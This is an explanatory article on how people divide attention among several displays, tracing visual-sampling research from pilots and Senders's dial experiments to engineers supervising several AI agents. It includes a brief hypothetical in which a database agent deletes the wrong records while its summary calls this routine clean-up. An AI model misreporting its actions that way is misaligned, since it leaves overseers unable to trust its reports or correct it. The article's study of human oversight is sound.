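# How people divide their attention when monitoring several displays of AI output

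## What does it mean to monitor several AI systems at once?

Monitoring several AI systems at once means tracking what each one is doing, on more displays than one person can read at the same time, and stepping in when one goes wrong. The person has to choose which display to look at, how often and for how long. Psychologists have studied that choice since about 1950, mostly in people watching instruments. It now also arises with AI programs, which work for minutes or hours without a human command at each step. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the human role as shifting from commanding to supervising, which includes dividing limited attention among many programs.

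*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means continuously observing a system's behaviour and outputs and comparing them with some benchmark. Intervening covers correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. Attention matters to both, because a person has to look at a display before they can correct an error on it.

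### Four agents and one engineer

An engineer might have four AI agents running at once. An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, running commands and editing files. One agent is fixing a bug in a checkout page, another is writing tests, a third is upgrading an old software library, and the fourth is cleaning up records in a live customer database. The engineer monitors them through their logs, a list of alerts and a chart of what each agent has spent.

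Most of this set-up exists. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a screen called agent view as a research preview in May 2026 (*Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's product documentation shows four sessions grouped by whether they need input, are working or have finished, and each row has a name, the latest status or question, and a time. GitHub, which hosts software projects, had already put session logs beside the changed files on one page (*A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks*, 2025). Without such screens, people improvise. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three, across terminal windows, log files and extra monitors. The spending chart is an addition to the example, but it is plausible because Foster sketches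 an agent whose costs become visible only after it has exceeded its budget.

The engineer is a *supervisor*, a person who watches automated systems and steps in when necessary rather than doing the task by hand. A *channel* is one display, panel or stream that shows the state or output of one system. The database agent's log is a channel, and so is its line on the spending chart. The engineer cannot read every channel at once, so she looks at one and then another, which is called *sampling*.

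Researchers measure sampling in two main ways. *Glance rate* is how often a person looks at a channel. *Attention share* is the percentage of the total time the person spends looking at it. Suppose that in ten minutes the engineer looks at the database log 20 times for six seconds each, and at the spending chart 20 times for one second each. Both have a glance rate of two per minute, but the log's attention share is 20% and the chart's is about 3%.

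Channels also differ in bandwidth and event rate. *Bandwidth*, strictly, is the highest frequency in a changing signal, measured in hertz. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz swings back and forth at most about once every two seconds. Informally, bandwidth means how fast a channel changes. *Event rate* is how often something that calls for action occurs on the channel. A log that scrolls at full speed for an hour has a high bandwidth in the informal sense, but its event rate is zero if nobody needs to act on anything in it.

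Four things can draw the engineer to one channel over another, and the psychologist Christopher Wickens combined them in a model called *SEEV*, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. *Salience* is how strongly a channel catches her eye through motion, colour or sudden change, as when a row turns yellow and blinks. *Expectancy* is her learned belief about how often the channel shows something new. *Value* is what is at stake if she misses an event; a wrong deletion in the customer database would do more harm than a badly written test. *Effort*, or access cost, is the time and the physical or mental work needed to bring a channel into view. In agent view she can read a row at a glance, press one key to open a panel with the agent's latest output, and press another to open the full transcript, which takes over the terminal and hides the list. The fullest account of an agent's work therefore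 takes the most effort to reach.

If the spending line was close to the budget when the engineer last looked, she has reason to look again soon, but she can wait longer if it had barely moved. Using what she last saw to decide when to look again is called *conditional sampling*. If all four agents have worked well for a month and she stops opening their logs, that may be *complacency*, which here means checking automation less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Checking rarely is not complacency when failures are rare and do little harm.

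### Why the supervisor has to sample

Sharp vision comes from the fovea. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, report that it takes up 1% or less of the retina's surface but accounts for half of the visual cortex. Definitions of its extent vary. Keshvari and Rosenholtz (2016), in *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding*, define it as the central one to two degrees of the visual field, while *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* uses a foveal area about five degrees across. On a monitor 60 cm away, two degrees is roughly 2 cm wide and five degrees is roughly 5 cm, so either covers a few words of a log.

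Spatial resolution drops quickly outside that patch. At 20 degrees from the point of gaze, it is a tenth of its central value, according to *Exogeneous Spatial Cueing beyond the Near Periphery*. At the same viewing distance, 20 degrees is about 22 cm, which is often still on the same monitor.

*Crowding*, more than blur, prevents people from reading a whole screen at once. In crowding, an object away from the point of gaze becomes hard to identify when other objects are close to it, and the spacing it needs grows with its distance from the gaze. Keshvari and Rosenholtz point out that if loss of sharpness were the only limit, a person could read an entire page of 12-point text without moving their eyes. Text is close to a worst case for crowding, since nearly every letter has neighbours. A single status light with empty space around it should be affected much less.

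Even a supervisor with perfect peripheral vision would not have time to read everything several agents write. Long and colleagues cite an average adult reading speed of 238 words per minute, or about 5.3 tokens per second (a token is the unit in which language models produce text, roughly three quarters of an English word). The coding agents in a study they cite produced 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second. Four agents writing continuously at that speed would produce about 136 to 187 tokens per second, and a supervisor reading continuously would get through 3 or 4% of it. Real agents pause to run tests or wait for an answer, so she could read a larger share than that, but even with many pauses they would write more than she could read. Long and colleagues also quote an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words for a single user task, which would take more than 13 minutes to read, so four such tasks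 would take most of an hour.

### What the corner of the eye can do

People can use peripheral vision to take in the gist of a scene, follow several moving objects at once, judge the average size of the items in a group, and notice an item that differs sharply from its surroundings, according to a review by Vater and colleagues of 60 papers on driving, walking and aviation. Drivers and pilots use it to monitor road edges, traffic signs and malfunctioning lights. Peripheral vision also guides the next eye movement, because the visual system has to pick out a target before the eyes jump to it.

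This suggests that the engineer could probably read the database log and still notice that a row elsewhere on the screen had turned yellow, but she would have to look at the row to tell what it said.

She might also miss the change. People find it hard to spot a difference between two versions of a picture when a brief blank frame between them disrupts the motion cue. *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes this effect, called change blindness, partly to the limits of peripheral vision. Something similar presumably happens when a supervisor switches to another window and back. The row changed colour while it was out of view, so she saw no flicker that would have drawn her attention to it.

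Peripheral vision also makes attention harder to measure. An eye tracker records where the fovea points, but Vater and colleagues warn that eye movements alone do not show what a person has picked up from the periphery. Glance rate and attention share therefore measure looking, and a person may know more about a channel than either figure suggests.

### How an AI supervisor's channels differ from a dial

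The classic display in this research is a dial with a moving pointer. In experiments by the American researcher John Senders, people watched several dials and pressed a button whenever a pointer passed a set mark. Such a dial takes a fraction of a second to read, and people know beforehand what counts as an event. The dial shows only its current reading, so people miss a crossing if the pointer swings back before they look.

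*Moving numbers*, such as a spending total or an error count, come closest to this. They have a value and often a limit, and the idea of bandwidth applies to them fairly well. However, total spending only rises, so a supervisor who looks late can still see the overrun. The number can also lag behind the event. In Foster's example, the supervisor could watch the chart constantly and still learn of the cost too late.

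*Scrolling text*, such as logs and reasoning traces (an agent's running account of its own steps), has no marked limit, and a glance takes in only a fragment. Bandwidth in hertz has no obvious meaning here, because lines per second measure how fast the text moves, not how often its meaning changes. But the text remains available, so a supervisor who missed something can scroll back. Agent view also shows a one-line summary for each agent, which is quicker to read. While an agent is working, that line changes at most once every 15 seconds, so looking more often brings no new text. A small language model writes a fresh summary at the end of each turn, so the supervisor is then reading one model's account of another's work.

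*Finished outputs awaiting review* do not change, so their bandwidth is zero, yet they may need more of the supervisor's time than anything else on the screen. For software agents, the usual form is the pull request, a package of code changes that waits for approval before it joins the main project. Long and colleagues cite a reading speed of 20 to 40 lines of code per minute for a person who is concentrating, against 140 to 200 for an agent writing them. At the person's speed, a change of 600 lines takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. That is too long for a glance, and the supervisor's problem starts to look more like managing a queue than scanning a panel.

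*Permission requests* arrive one at a time and hold up the agent's work until someone answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes requests to run a command, modify a file or reach an external resource. Someone monitoring a dial only has to notice a signal and press the same button each time. Here the supervisor also has to judge the request, which can mean working out what a command would do and whether it fits the task she set. A late response leaves the agent idle, and a careless approval may cause damage that she can't undo by checking later. Reaching the request can also take more effort, because in agent view a reply typed into the quick panel does not answer a permission prompt, and the supervisor has to open the full session.

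*Alerts* come to the supervisor, who does not have to look for them. Agent view sends a notification when an agent starts to need input, finishes or fails. This is useful, but it covers only the conditions somebody built in. If the database agent already has permission to delete records and is deleting the wrong ones, it may trigger no notification until the job is over. Unlike a pointer past its mark, which is itself the event, an alert shows only that a program has classified something as an event. The absence of an alert can therefore mean either that all is well or that the program did not recognise the trouble.

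All five kinds share a further difficulty because, as Gaube and colleagues note, the signals from AI systems are often probabilistic, can drift over time, and sometimes emerge only in aggregate or across several components. Unlike the pointer on a dial, which has a fixed meaning, a log line that was harmless on Monday may be a sign of trouble on Thursday, after someone has changed the model or the task.

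### Where the research began

This line of research began with aircraft pilots. Around 1950, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded pilots' eye movements during instrument-landing approaches, when pilots have to rely on the instrument panel. According to *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020), Fitts's group concluded that how often pilots glanced at an instrument indicated its relative importance.

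A count of glances doesn't show why a pilot looks often at an instrument. A mistake there might be deadly, or the needle might move so quickly that the last reading is soon out of date. The count also doesn't show how often the pilot *should* look, or how many more instruments a designer could add before the pilot falls behind. Senders found the purely descriptive approach unsatisfying ("That lack of analyticity was displeasing", he wrote) and looked for a mathematical account of how an ideal observer would sample a set of dials.

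Most of the evidence since then comes from dials in laboratories, cockpits, vehicles and, more recently, virtual reality. Research on people who supervise AI agents is new, and much of it consists of interviews, surveys and short trials with software developers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115; Long and colleagues followed their 14 interviews with a trial of 16 developers. Applying a cockpit result to a screen full of agents is therefore an inference. The limits of vision carry over well, because the fovea is just as small when a person reads a log as when they read an altimeter. The looking habits people form on dials may not carry over, because a dial can be read against a fixed mark in a third of a second, while agent text can take minutes to read and has no such mark.

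## How often should a supervisor look at each display?

Looking at one display takes time away from the others, so a supervisor has to weigh that time against what she might miss by not looking. John Senders gave the earliest mathematical answer in the 1950s, based mainly on how fast each signal changes. Later models added how close the last reading was to a limit, the harm from missing an event, and the time or effort a look takes. All of these models describe an ideal observer, and real people deviate from them.

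### The sampling theorem

Senders found his starting point in communications engineering. The *sampling theorem*, named after Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, gives the smallest number of separate readings from which someone could reconstruct a continuously changing signal. If the highest frequency in the signal is W hertz, the readings have to come at least 2W times per second. (Strictly, they have to come slightly more often, because readings at exactly 2W can all fall at moments when the wave passes through zero.)

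Suppose a pointer swings left and right once every two seconds, and an observer also looks once every two seconds. She sees it at the same point of its swing each time, so it seems to stand still. If she looks every 2.1 seconds, she sees it a little further along each time, so it seems to drift slowly. She can rule out these mistakes only by looking more than twice per full swing.

Eisma and colleagues demonstrate the theorem with a signal made of two waves, one at 0.03 Hz and one at 0.48 Hz. Taking 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 readings per second was too infrequent to recover the signal. One reading per second was enough because it is more than twice the highest frequency, or 0.96 per second. Senders used far less regular signals for his dials. He drove each pointer with a sum of more than 40 waves so that observers could not learn the pattern, though he knew the highest frequency exactly.

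### How much time a set of dials takes

Senders's *periodic sampling model* describes an observer who looks at every dial at regular intervals, exactly as often as the theorem requires. If a glance lasts D seconds, the dial takes up this share of her time:

T = 2W × D

If a dial's signal has a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz and each glance lasts 0.3 seconds, about as long as the eye typically rests on one spot, then T is 2 × 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.288. The observer would spend 28.8 of every 100 seconds on that dial.

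The observer can keep up only if the T values of all her dials add up to 1 or less. Aircraft designers had a use for such a test. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, recall the fear that every new instrument would overload the pilot's eyes, which nobody could confirm or dismiss without estimating the load. At 0.3 seconds per glance, four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz would take up 72% of the observer's time. Adding a fifth dial at 0.40 Hz would raise the total to 96%, but one at 0.48 Hz would raise it to 100.8%, just over the limit.

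The length of a glance depends on how precisely the observer has to read the dial. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, proposed the formula

D = a + b × log₂(A/E)

where A is the typical size of the signal's swings and E is the error the observer can tolerate. The constant a covers moving the eyes and the shortest possible fixation, and b is the time needed to take in one bit of information. Halving the tolerable error adds one bit, and so b seconds, to every glance.

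The same formula shows why an ideal observer would not look more often than the theorem requires. Readings taken close together resemble each other, so each one provides less new information and takes less time to absorb. But every glance also takes a fixed time a, so looking more often increases the total time spent.

Applying the capacity test to AI agents is an inference. A log has no bandwidth in hertz, but multiplying looks per hour by minutes per look still gives a share of the supervisor's time. Suppose the engineer with four agents looks at each for one minute every ten minutes. That takes 24 minutes of each hour, a share of 0.4. If the agents together also finish two code changes an hour and she needs 20 minutes to review each, the reviews add 0.67. The total, most of it from reviews, is 1.07, so she falls behind.

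Even if the total is below 1, the supervisor may not be able to look at every source on time. Senders and his co-authors assumed that an observer can attend to only one source at a time, so a source that needs checking while the observer is busy with another has to wait. They proposed using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how often this would happen and how many events the observer would miss.

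A standard formula for a single queue gives a rough estimate of the delays. It assumes that looks are needed at random moments and that each takes 0.3 seconds. An observer who is busy 72% of the time would then be about 0.4 seconds late on average. At 95%, the average delay would be nearly three seconds, far too long for the 0.64 Hz dial, which needs a reading every 0.78 seconds. The formula overestimates the delays somewhat because it lets a dial join the queue again while it is still waiting to be read. Even so, a designer who fills 95% of the observer's time leaves her almost no slack.

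### What if the looks are random?

Senders himself called the periodic sampler "simple and *unrealistic*". An observer could check several dials at strictly regular intervals only if those intervals fit together into a repeating sequence, which they almost never do with real instruments.

In his *random constrained sampling model*, the observer knows the bandwidths but otherwise looks at random. The chance that her next look lands on a given dial is that dial's bandwidth divided by the sum of all the bandwidths. For the four dials above, the sum is 1.20 Hz, so the chance for the 0.16 Hz dial is 0.16/1.20, or 13.3%. The average gap between looks is the glance duration divided by this probability, or 0.3/0.133 = 2.25 seconds for this dial.

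| Bandwidth | Longest gap the theorem allows, 1/(2W) | Share of time needed, 2W × 0.3 s | Chance that the next look lands here | Average gap with random looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 Hz | 6.25 s | 4.8% | 6.7% | 4.50 s |
| 0.16 Hz | 3.13 s | 9.6% | 13.3% | 2.25 s |
| 0.32 Hz | 1.56 s | 19.2% | 26.7% | 1.13 s |
| 0.64 Hz | 0.78 s | 38.4% | 53.3% | 0.56 s |

The required looks would take only 72% of this observer's time, but she never rests, so her average gaps are shorter than the theorem's maximum. But random gaps vary so much that 21 to 25% of those on each of the four dials would still be too long. An observer who looks at random therefore needs a lot of spare time to match a regular schedule.

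The random model also matters for interpreting eye-tracking data. When two looks in a row land on the same dial, the recording shows one long glance. Senders corrected for this by dividing the duration of a single look by 1 − p, where p is the chance of a look landing on that dial. If every look lasts 0.3 seconds, the average recorded glance would last 0.35 seconds at the 0.16 Hz dial and 0.64 seconds at the 0.64 Hz dial. Merging looks also reduces the number of recorded glances. The fastest dial would get 0.83 per second and the next fastest 0.65, a difference of about a quarter, although the fastest dial has twice the bandwidth. A researcher who used only glance rate would therefore underestimate how much more attention the fastest dial gets.

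Eye movements between dials can mislead in a similar way. Senders and colleagues reported in 1969 that the early Air Force studies took the pattern of pilots' eye movements between instruments as a direct sign of how well designers had arranged the panel. But if the looks are random, 46% of visible movements among these four dials would be between the two fastest, because both get so many looks. Frequent movement between an agent's log and its spending chart, for example, wouldn't prove that the supervisor was comparing them.

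### When to look again after a worrying reading

Neither the periodic nor the random observer uses what she has just seen to decide when to look again. Senders illustrated this gap with the example of someone reading on a lawn near a swimming pool while an infant crawls about. The reader wants to read as much as possible and still catch the infant before it falls in. It makes sense to look up again sooner if the infant was close to the edge at the last look, if it was heading for the water, or if it generally moves around a lot. Of these, only how much the infant moves around corresponds to bandwidth, while its position and direction are known from the latest look.

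Senders's *conditional sampling model* turns this into a calculation. It starts from the signal's *autocorrelation*, written ρ, which is the correlation between the signal now and the same signal τ seconds later. At τ = 0 it is 1, and as time passes it falls towards zero, with some ripples. For a signal that contains all frequencies up to W in equal measure, the formula is

ρ(τ) = sin(2πWτ) / (2πWτ)

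Suppose the observer last read the pointer at Y, the signal averages zero, and its standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) is σ. Her best guess for the pointer's position after τ seconds, and the SD of the error in that guess, are

expected position = ρ × Y

uncertainty = σ × √(1 − ρ²)

Right after the look, ρ is 1, so she expects the pointer to be where she saw it and has no uncertainty. Much later, ρ is near zero, so her old reading is useless and she knows only the signal's general range.

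Eisma and colleagues work through a case with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz, an SD of 100°, a limit at 100° and a last reading of 70°. After 0.1 seconds, ρ is about 0.985. The pointer's expected position is 68.9° and the uncertainty is 100 × √(1 − 0.985²), or about 17.3°. The limit is therefore 31.1° above the expected position, roughly 1.8 times the uncertainty. On a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the pointer has a 3.6% chance of being past the limit, so the supervisor has little reason to look again yet.

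The chance then climbs quickly, peaks at about 24% after 0.47 seconds, and settles near 16%, the share of time this pointer spends above 100° in the long run. In one version of the model, the observer looks again when the chance peaks. In another, she looks again as soon as it passes a threshold she chose in advance. With a threshold of 10%, she would look again about 0.15 seconds after a reading of 70° and about 0.53 seconds after a reading of 0°. A normal glance lasts longer than 0.15 seconds, so after a reading of 70° she would keep looking.

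These are the chances that the pointer is past the limit when she next looks, not that it has crossed at some point since her last look. The calculation assumes that she notices only where the pointer is. If she also sees which way it is moving and how fast, she can predict further ahead and look less often.

With conditional sampling, how often a supervisor looks at a display depends on more than its bandwidth. The sampling theorem applies to someone who wants to reconstruct the whole signal, but Senders and his co-authors pointed out in 1966 that most people who monitor instruments only want to know whether a reading has left its safe range, a task they called check-reading. The participants in Senders's earlier experiment had been check-reading too, but their sampling rates followed bandwidth because every signal had the same power and the same limits. If the limits had differed, the rates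 should not have been proportional to bandwidth.

For example, suppose the limit on the 0.48 Hz dial were at 300° instead of 100°. The periodic observer would still give it 28.8% of her time. A check-reader who last saw the pointer at zero and accepts a 1% risk would never need to look again, because the chance of finding it past 300° never rises above about 0.13%. So a number that changes quickly on a screen of agents may need very little checking if it stays far from any value that matters.

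An agent's spending is an even simpler case. If the budget is $50, the chart shows $40 and the agent can't spend more than $2 a minute, the engineer can safely leave the chart alone for five minutes. If the chart shows $10, she can leave it for 20. She needs an up-to-date chart and a reliable figure for the maximum spending rate, but she doesn't need to know the bandwidth.

Text gives a supervisor weaker grounds for prediction. An agent whose tests have just failed three times probably deserves an earlier look than one whose tests all pass, but nobody has an autocorrelation function for agent logs. A supervisor may also need to return to text that isn't changing. In the 1966 account, an observer becomes less certain of a reading partly because the signal changes and partly because she forgets what she saw, and both create the same need to look. An engineer who returns to a half-reviewed code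 change after an hour may have to reread it even though no line has changed.

### What a miss costs and what a look costs

The 10% threshold in the example above was arbitrary. Senders and colleagues suggested in 1966 that it should depend on the cost of looking and the cost of an out-of-range value. In the simplest case, if a look costs the equivalent of $0.50 and would prevent a $50 loss when the value is out of range, looking is worthwhile once the chance of an out-of-range value reaches 1%. If the loss would be $5, the chance has to reach 10%.

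Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, applied similar reasoning to a whole cockpit. He had in mind the pilot of a high-performance jet, who has many instruments to check, some of them unimportant in a given phase of flight. In the model, each instrument has a threshold and a penalty for exceeding it. Whenever the pilot is free to look, each instrument's priority depends on both the chance that it has passed its threshold and the penalty if it has. The pilot looks at the instrument with the highest priority while the others wait. Walden, in *A queueing model of pilot decision making in a multi-task flight*, later applied queueing theory to a pilot who shares decisions with a computer, which is closer to supervising AI.

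Carbonell's approach might work as follows for the four agents. The engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent writing tests has gone wrong since she last looked, which would cost about $10 to fix. She puts the chance for the database agent at only 2%, but a mistake there would cost $1,000. Multiplying chance by cost gives $2 for the test agent and $20 for the database agent, so she should open the database agent's log first. Once she finds no problem there, its priority drops close to zero and begins to build up again, and she checks the test agent next.

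Carbonell's model determines which instrument to look at next. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, addressed how long a supervisor should wait before looking at a process again. In his set-up, the supervisor resets the controls each time she looks, using the best information she has. Sheridan used preposterior analysis, which means working out the value of information before getting it. For each possible reading, the supervisor considers what she would do and how much better off she would be than if she hadn't looked. She then averages these gains, weighted by how likely each reading is, and compares the average with what she gives up by looking.

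Looking at a display is valuable only if it could change what the supervisor does. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the database agent is deleting the wrong records, and stopping it now would save $500. Looking is then worth 0.02 × $500 = $10, well above a cost of $0.50. If she cannot stop the agent or restore the records, looking has no value for limiting the loss, however large the loss is.

*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) traces the SEEV model (salience, effort, expectancy, value) to queueing models and Sheridan's paper, among other sources. The model can also serve, according to the paper, as an expected-value rule for where a person *should* look. In that rule, expectancy depends on bandwidth, and value is the importance of the task multiplied by the display's relevance to it. Effort belongs in the rule because the effort of looking counts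 against the benefit. Salience seems harder to justify, since a blinking row is worth looking at only if blinking is associated with something important.

### The square-root rule

A short formula combines the stakes with the time and effort each look takes. It is an illustration, much simpler than Carbonell's or Sheridan's models, and nobody has tested it on people who supervise AI agents.

Suppose failures on a channel arise at random at an average rate of λ per hour. A failure costs c dollars per hour until the supervisor sees it, and each look costs k dollars. If she looks every τ hours, a failure will on average have been running for half an interval when she finds it, so it costs cτ/2. Her total loss per hour, from undetected failures and from looking, is

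loss = λcτ/2 + k/τ

Long intervals make the first term large, and short ones make the second term large. The total is smallest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

τ = √(2k/λc)

A supervisor should look at a display again when the loss she can expect to have built up since her last look equals what she would lose by looking.

Suppose an agent fails once per 100 hours of work (λ = 0.01) and a failure costs $600 an hour until someone notices. Each look takes 30 seconds of an engineer's time, which costs $0.50 at $60 an hour. The best interval between looks is then √(1/6) hours, or about 24 minutes. At that interval, undetected failures and looks each cost about $1.22 an hour.

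Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than the factors that determine it. If a failure does four times as much damage, the interval halves to about 12 minutes. If a look takes four times as long, perhaps because the engineer has to open another window and find her place in a long transcript, the interval doubles to about 49 minutes. An agent that fails a hundred times less often needs a look only every four hours.

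The supervisor doesn't need precise figures. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total loss by only 25%, so she can misjudge the failure rate by a factor of four and still do fairly well. Looking too often adds as much loss as looking too rarely by the same factor. People may tend to look too often. When Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly fluctuating signal at their own pace, they tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when the best strategy called for them. That was a prediction task, though, and someone with four agents to supervise and her own job to do may well look too rarely.

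With several agents, k should also include whatever the supervisor neglects elsewhere while she looks at one of them. The rule may then require more looking than she has time for. If every look takes equally long and has the same k, the best response is to lengthen all the intervals by the same factor. For example, if the rule requires 90 minutes of looking in an hour, she would make each interval 1.5 times as long. She would still check the high-stakes agents more often than the others.

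The square-root rule can give different visit rates from a queue like Carbonell's. Suppose the chance of a failure on each channel grows steadily after a look, and the supervisor always goes to the channel where that chance times the hourly loss from a failure is highest. A channel with four times the hourly loss then reaches the top of the queue four times as fast, so she visits it about four times as often. The square-root rule would have her visit it only twice as often, because extra looks at a channel bring less and less benefit. A failure there can't have been running for long, and at some point the time is better spent on a neglected channel.

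### When the square-root rule breaks down

The formula assumes that a failure does harm at a constant rate until the supervisor sees it, and that she recognises and stops it the first time she looks. Each of these assumptions can be false for real agents.

An error may do damage faster the longer it goes unnoticed, for example because other programs start to rely on a corrupted record. If the total damage grows with the square of the delay, the best interval between looks is inversely proportional to the cube root of the stakes, so the stakes have to rise eightfold, rather than fourfold, to halve the interval. The interval may be shorter or longer than it would be if damage accumulated at a constant rate, depending on how quickly the damage builds up.

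The risk of serious harm is a reason to look at a display more often only when looking can still reduce that harm. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong customer, the supervisor can't undo it by checking the display ten minutes later. Checking may prevent a second mistake, but to prevent the first, the agent would have needed the supervisor's approval before sending the file.

Other failures end by themselves. Suppose each lasts ten minutes and costs $600 an hour. With the figures above, the engineer shouldn't make routine checks. Most would find nothing, and a check that caught a failure would prevent only its last five minutes on average. In general, if failures are shorter than the interval that the square-root formula gives, regular checks cost more than they save. An alert that goes off when a failure begins would be more useful.

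The supervisor may also look at a failure and not recognise it. If each look has an independent 50% chance of catching it, the average delay rises from half an interval to one and a half intervals. The best interval falls from 24 minutes to about 14, and the total loss rises from $2.45 to $4.24 an hour. But misses are often not independent. If an agent's summary describes a wrong deletion as a routine clean-up, the engineer will probably believe it each time she reads it, and looking more often will only add to the cost. She would have to check something else, such as the records themselves.

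## Do people look more often at signals that change faster?

People who watch several dials look more often at the ones that change faster, though the difference is usually smaller than the sampling theorem implies. In the six-dial experiments described below, the fastest dial had 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest but drew only about 2.3 times as many glances. Senders believed that people learn which dials change most often. People also notice movement in their peripheral vision, and nobody has settled how much each contributes. This matters for AI supervision because the fastest-changing text on a screen may not be the most important.

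### Senders's own experiments

Senders first tested his theory on five undergraduates. They watched the four dials from the previous section's example (0.08 to 0.64 Hz) for an hour a day on 30 successive days, pressing a key whenever a pointer crossed its limit. A film camera among the dials recorded their eyes for a few minutes of each session, and Senders used the film to work out which dial each person was looking at.

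The glance rate rose almost in a straight line with bandwidth. With W as the bandwidth in hertz, the best-fitting line was

glances per second = 2.44W + 0.05

The sampling theorem requires a glance rate of twice the bandwidth (2W), so these people looked slightly more often than they needed to. The correlation between bandwidth and glance rate was 0.98, where 1 would mean that every point fell exactly on a straight line.

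The psychologist Neville Moray later took this result as a sign that Fitts's pilots may have looked at instruments because their needles moved fast, not because the instruments were important (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018, *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*). Nobody could check this, since Fitts's team had not recorded how the needles moved.

In the 1960s, Senders and colleagues set out to verify and extend what had been a single study. Five high-school students, each with at least ten hours of training, watched six dials, the slowest with a bandwidth of 0.03 Hz and the fastest with 0.48 Hz. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment with small changes. In one, for example, the signal on the 0.12 Hz dial jumped between two values. Over all four, the relation was again almost a straight line, with a correlation of 0.99, but the line was much flatter:

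glances per second = 0.61W + 0.18

These students looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the theorem requires, and at the slowest dial more than three times as often as it requires.

Senders studied only five people. His film ran at 12 frames per second, so he could time a glance to within a tenth of a second at best. He also had no record of where the pointers were at each moment, so he could show that people looked more at fast dials overall, but not whether a particular reading made them look again sooner.

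### A replication with 86 people

More than half a century later, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings per second. After 20 seconds of practice with a single dial, each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials whose pointers moved with Senders's bandwidths. The students pressed the space bar whenever any pointer crossed a dashed line on its dial, which happened about once a second across the six dials. The researchers recorded pointer positions, eye movements and key presses together.

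Their results were very close to Senders's:

glances per second = 0.64W + 0.20

Later papers from the same group differ on which study had which slope. In a 2020 review, Eisma and colleagues give 0.64 for the replication and 0.61 for Senders, while a 2023 paper reverses them. The 2018 paper supports the review, giving 0.61 for Senders and slopes from 0.61 to 0.68 for the replication's seven successive videos, with an average of 0.64.

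The match is surprising because Senders thought people needed long practice. In his experience, scanning took about ten hours to settle, and detection took nearly 25. He wrote of his theory that "no novices need apply". But the students in the replication were novices, and they gave faster dials a larger share of their attention within the first 15 seconds of a video. Practice made only a small difference after that.

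### Why six dials are too many

The 2020 review attributes the flatter six-dial line to overload, and the capacity test from the previous section gives this some support. At 0.3 seconds per glance, the six dials would take up 72% of an observer's time. But the glances in the replication were longer than that, and they lengthened with bandwidth. The best-fitting line was

glance duration in seconds = 0.43W + 0.38

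The table applies the replication's two fitted lines to each dial.

| Bandwidth | Glances per second the theorem requires | Glances per second people made | Glance duration | Share of time needed | Share of time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.39 s | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| 0.05 Hz | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.40 s | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.12 Hz | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.43 s | 10.4% | 11.9% |
| 0.20 Hz | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 s | 18.6% | 15.3% |
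| 0.32 Hz | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.52 s | 33.1% | 21.0% |
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.59 s | 56.3% | 29.7% |
| Total | 2.40 | 1.97 | | 125% | 96% |

At the speed these people read the dials, the theorem would have required about 125 seconds of looking in every 100 seconds. They were already looking at the dials almost all the time, so they could not have met this requirement by trying harder. They could have moved some time from the slow dials to the fast ones, but the total required would still have been too high.

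The 125% is not a hard limit, because people partly choose how long each glance lasts. Someone who sees a pointer close to its line may keep looking to watch it cross, which makes the average glance longer than a reading requires.

Overload also doesn't explain why the four-dial line was so steep. The four dials' bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz, the same total as for the six dials. By the replication's formula for glance duration, the four dials would have needed 138% of the observer's time, yet Senders's undergraduates kept up. They made about 3.1 glances per second in total, so their average glance can't have lasted more than about a third of a second. It is unclear why they were so quick. Thirty hours of practice may have helped, or, with only five people in each group, they may have happened to be faster.

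Senders suspected that memory was part of the reason. His six-dial set included two very slow dials, and he thought that people forgot where the pointers on those dials were and checked them again, which left less time for the fast ones.

Another proposal is that people read a pointer's speed as well as its position. An extension of the sampling theorem shows that such an observer needs W looks per second instead of 2W. This would halve the demand of the six dials to about 62%. But Eisma and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that the proposal applies to four dials as much as to six, so it can't explain why one line was four times as steep as the other.

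The theorem may also be the wrong standard for the slow dials. An observer who looks at the 0.03 Hz dial every 16 seconds can reconstruct the pointer's path afterwards, but the students had to press the space bar within half a second before or after a crossing for the press to count. Some of their extra looks at slow dials may therefore have been sensible.

### Looks follow what the pointer is doing

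Eisma and colleagues used the synchronised recordings to test Senders's idea of conditional sampling, which Senders had been unable to test himself. People were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near its line as when the pointer was 45° away. If people had looked at each dial at fixed intervals, the likelihood would have been the same in both cases.

People were also more likely to be looking at a dial while its pointer was moving fast, even if it usually moved slowly. In the rare moments when a pointer on a low-bandwidth dial reached about 40° per second, that dial got about as much attention as the high-bandwidth dials did.

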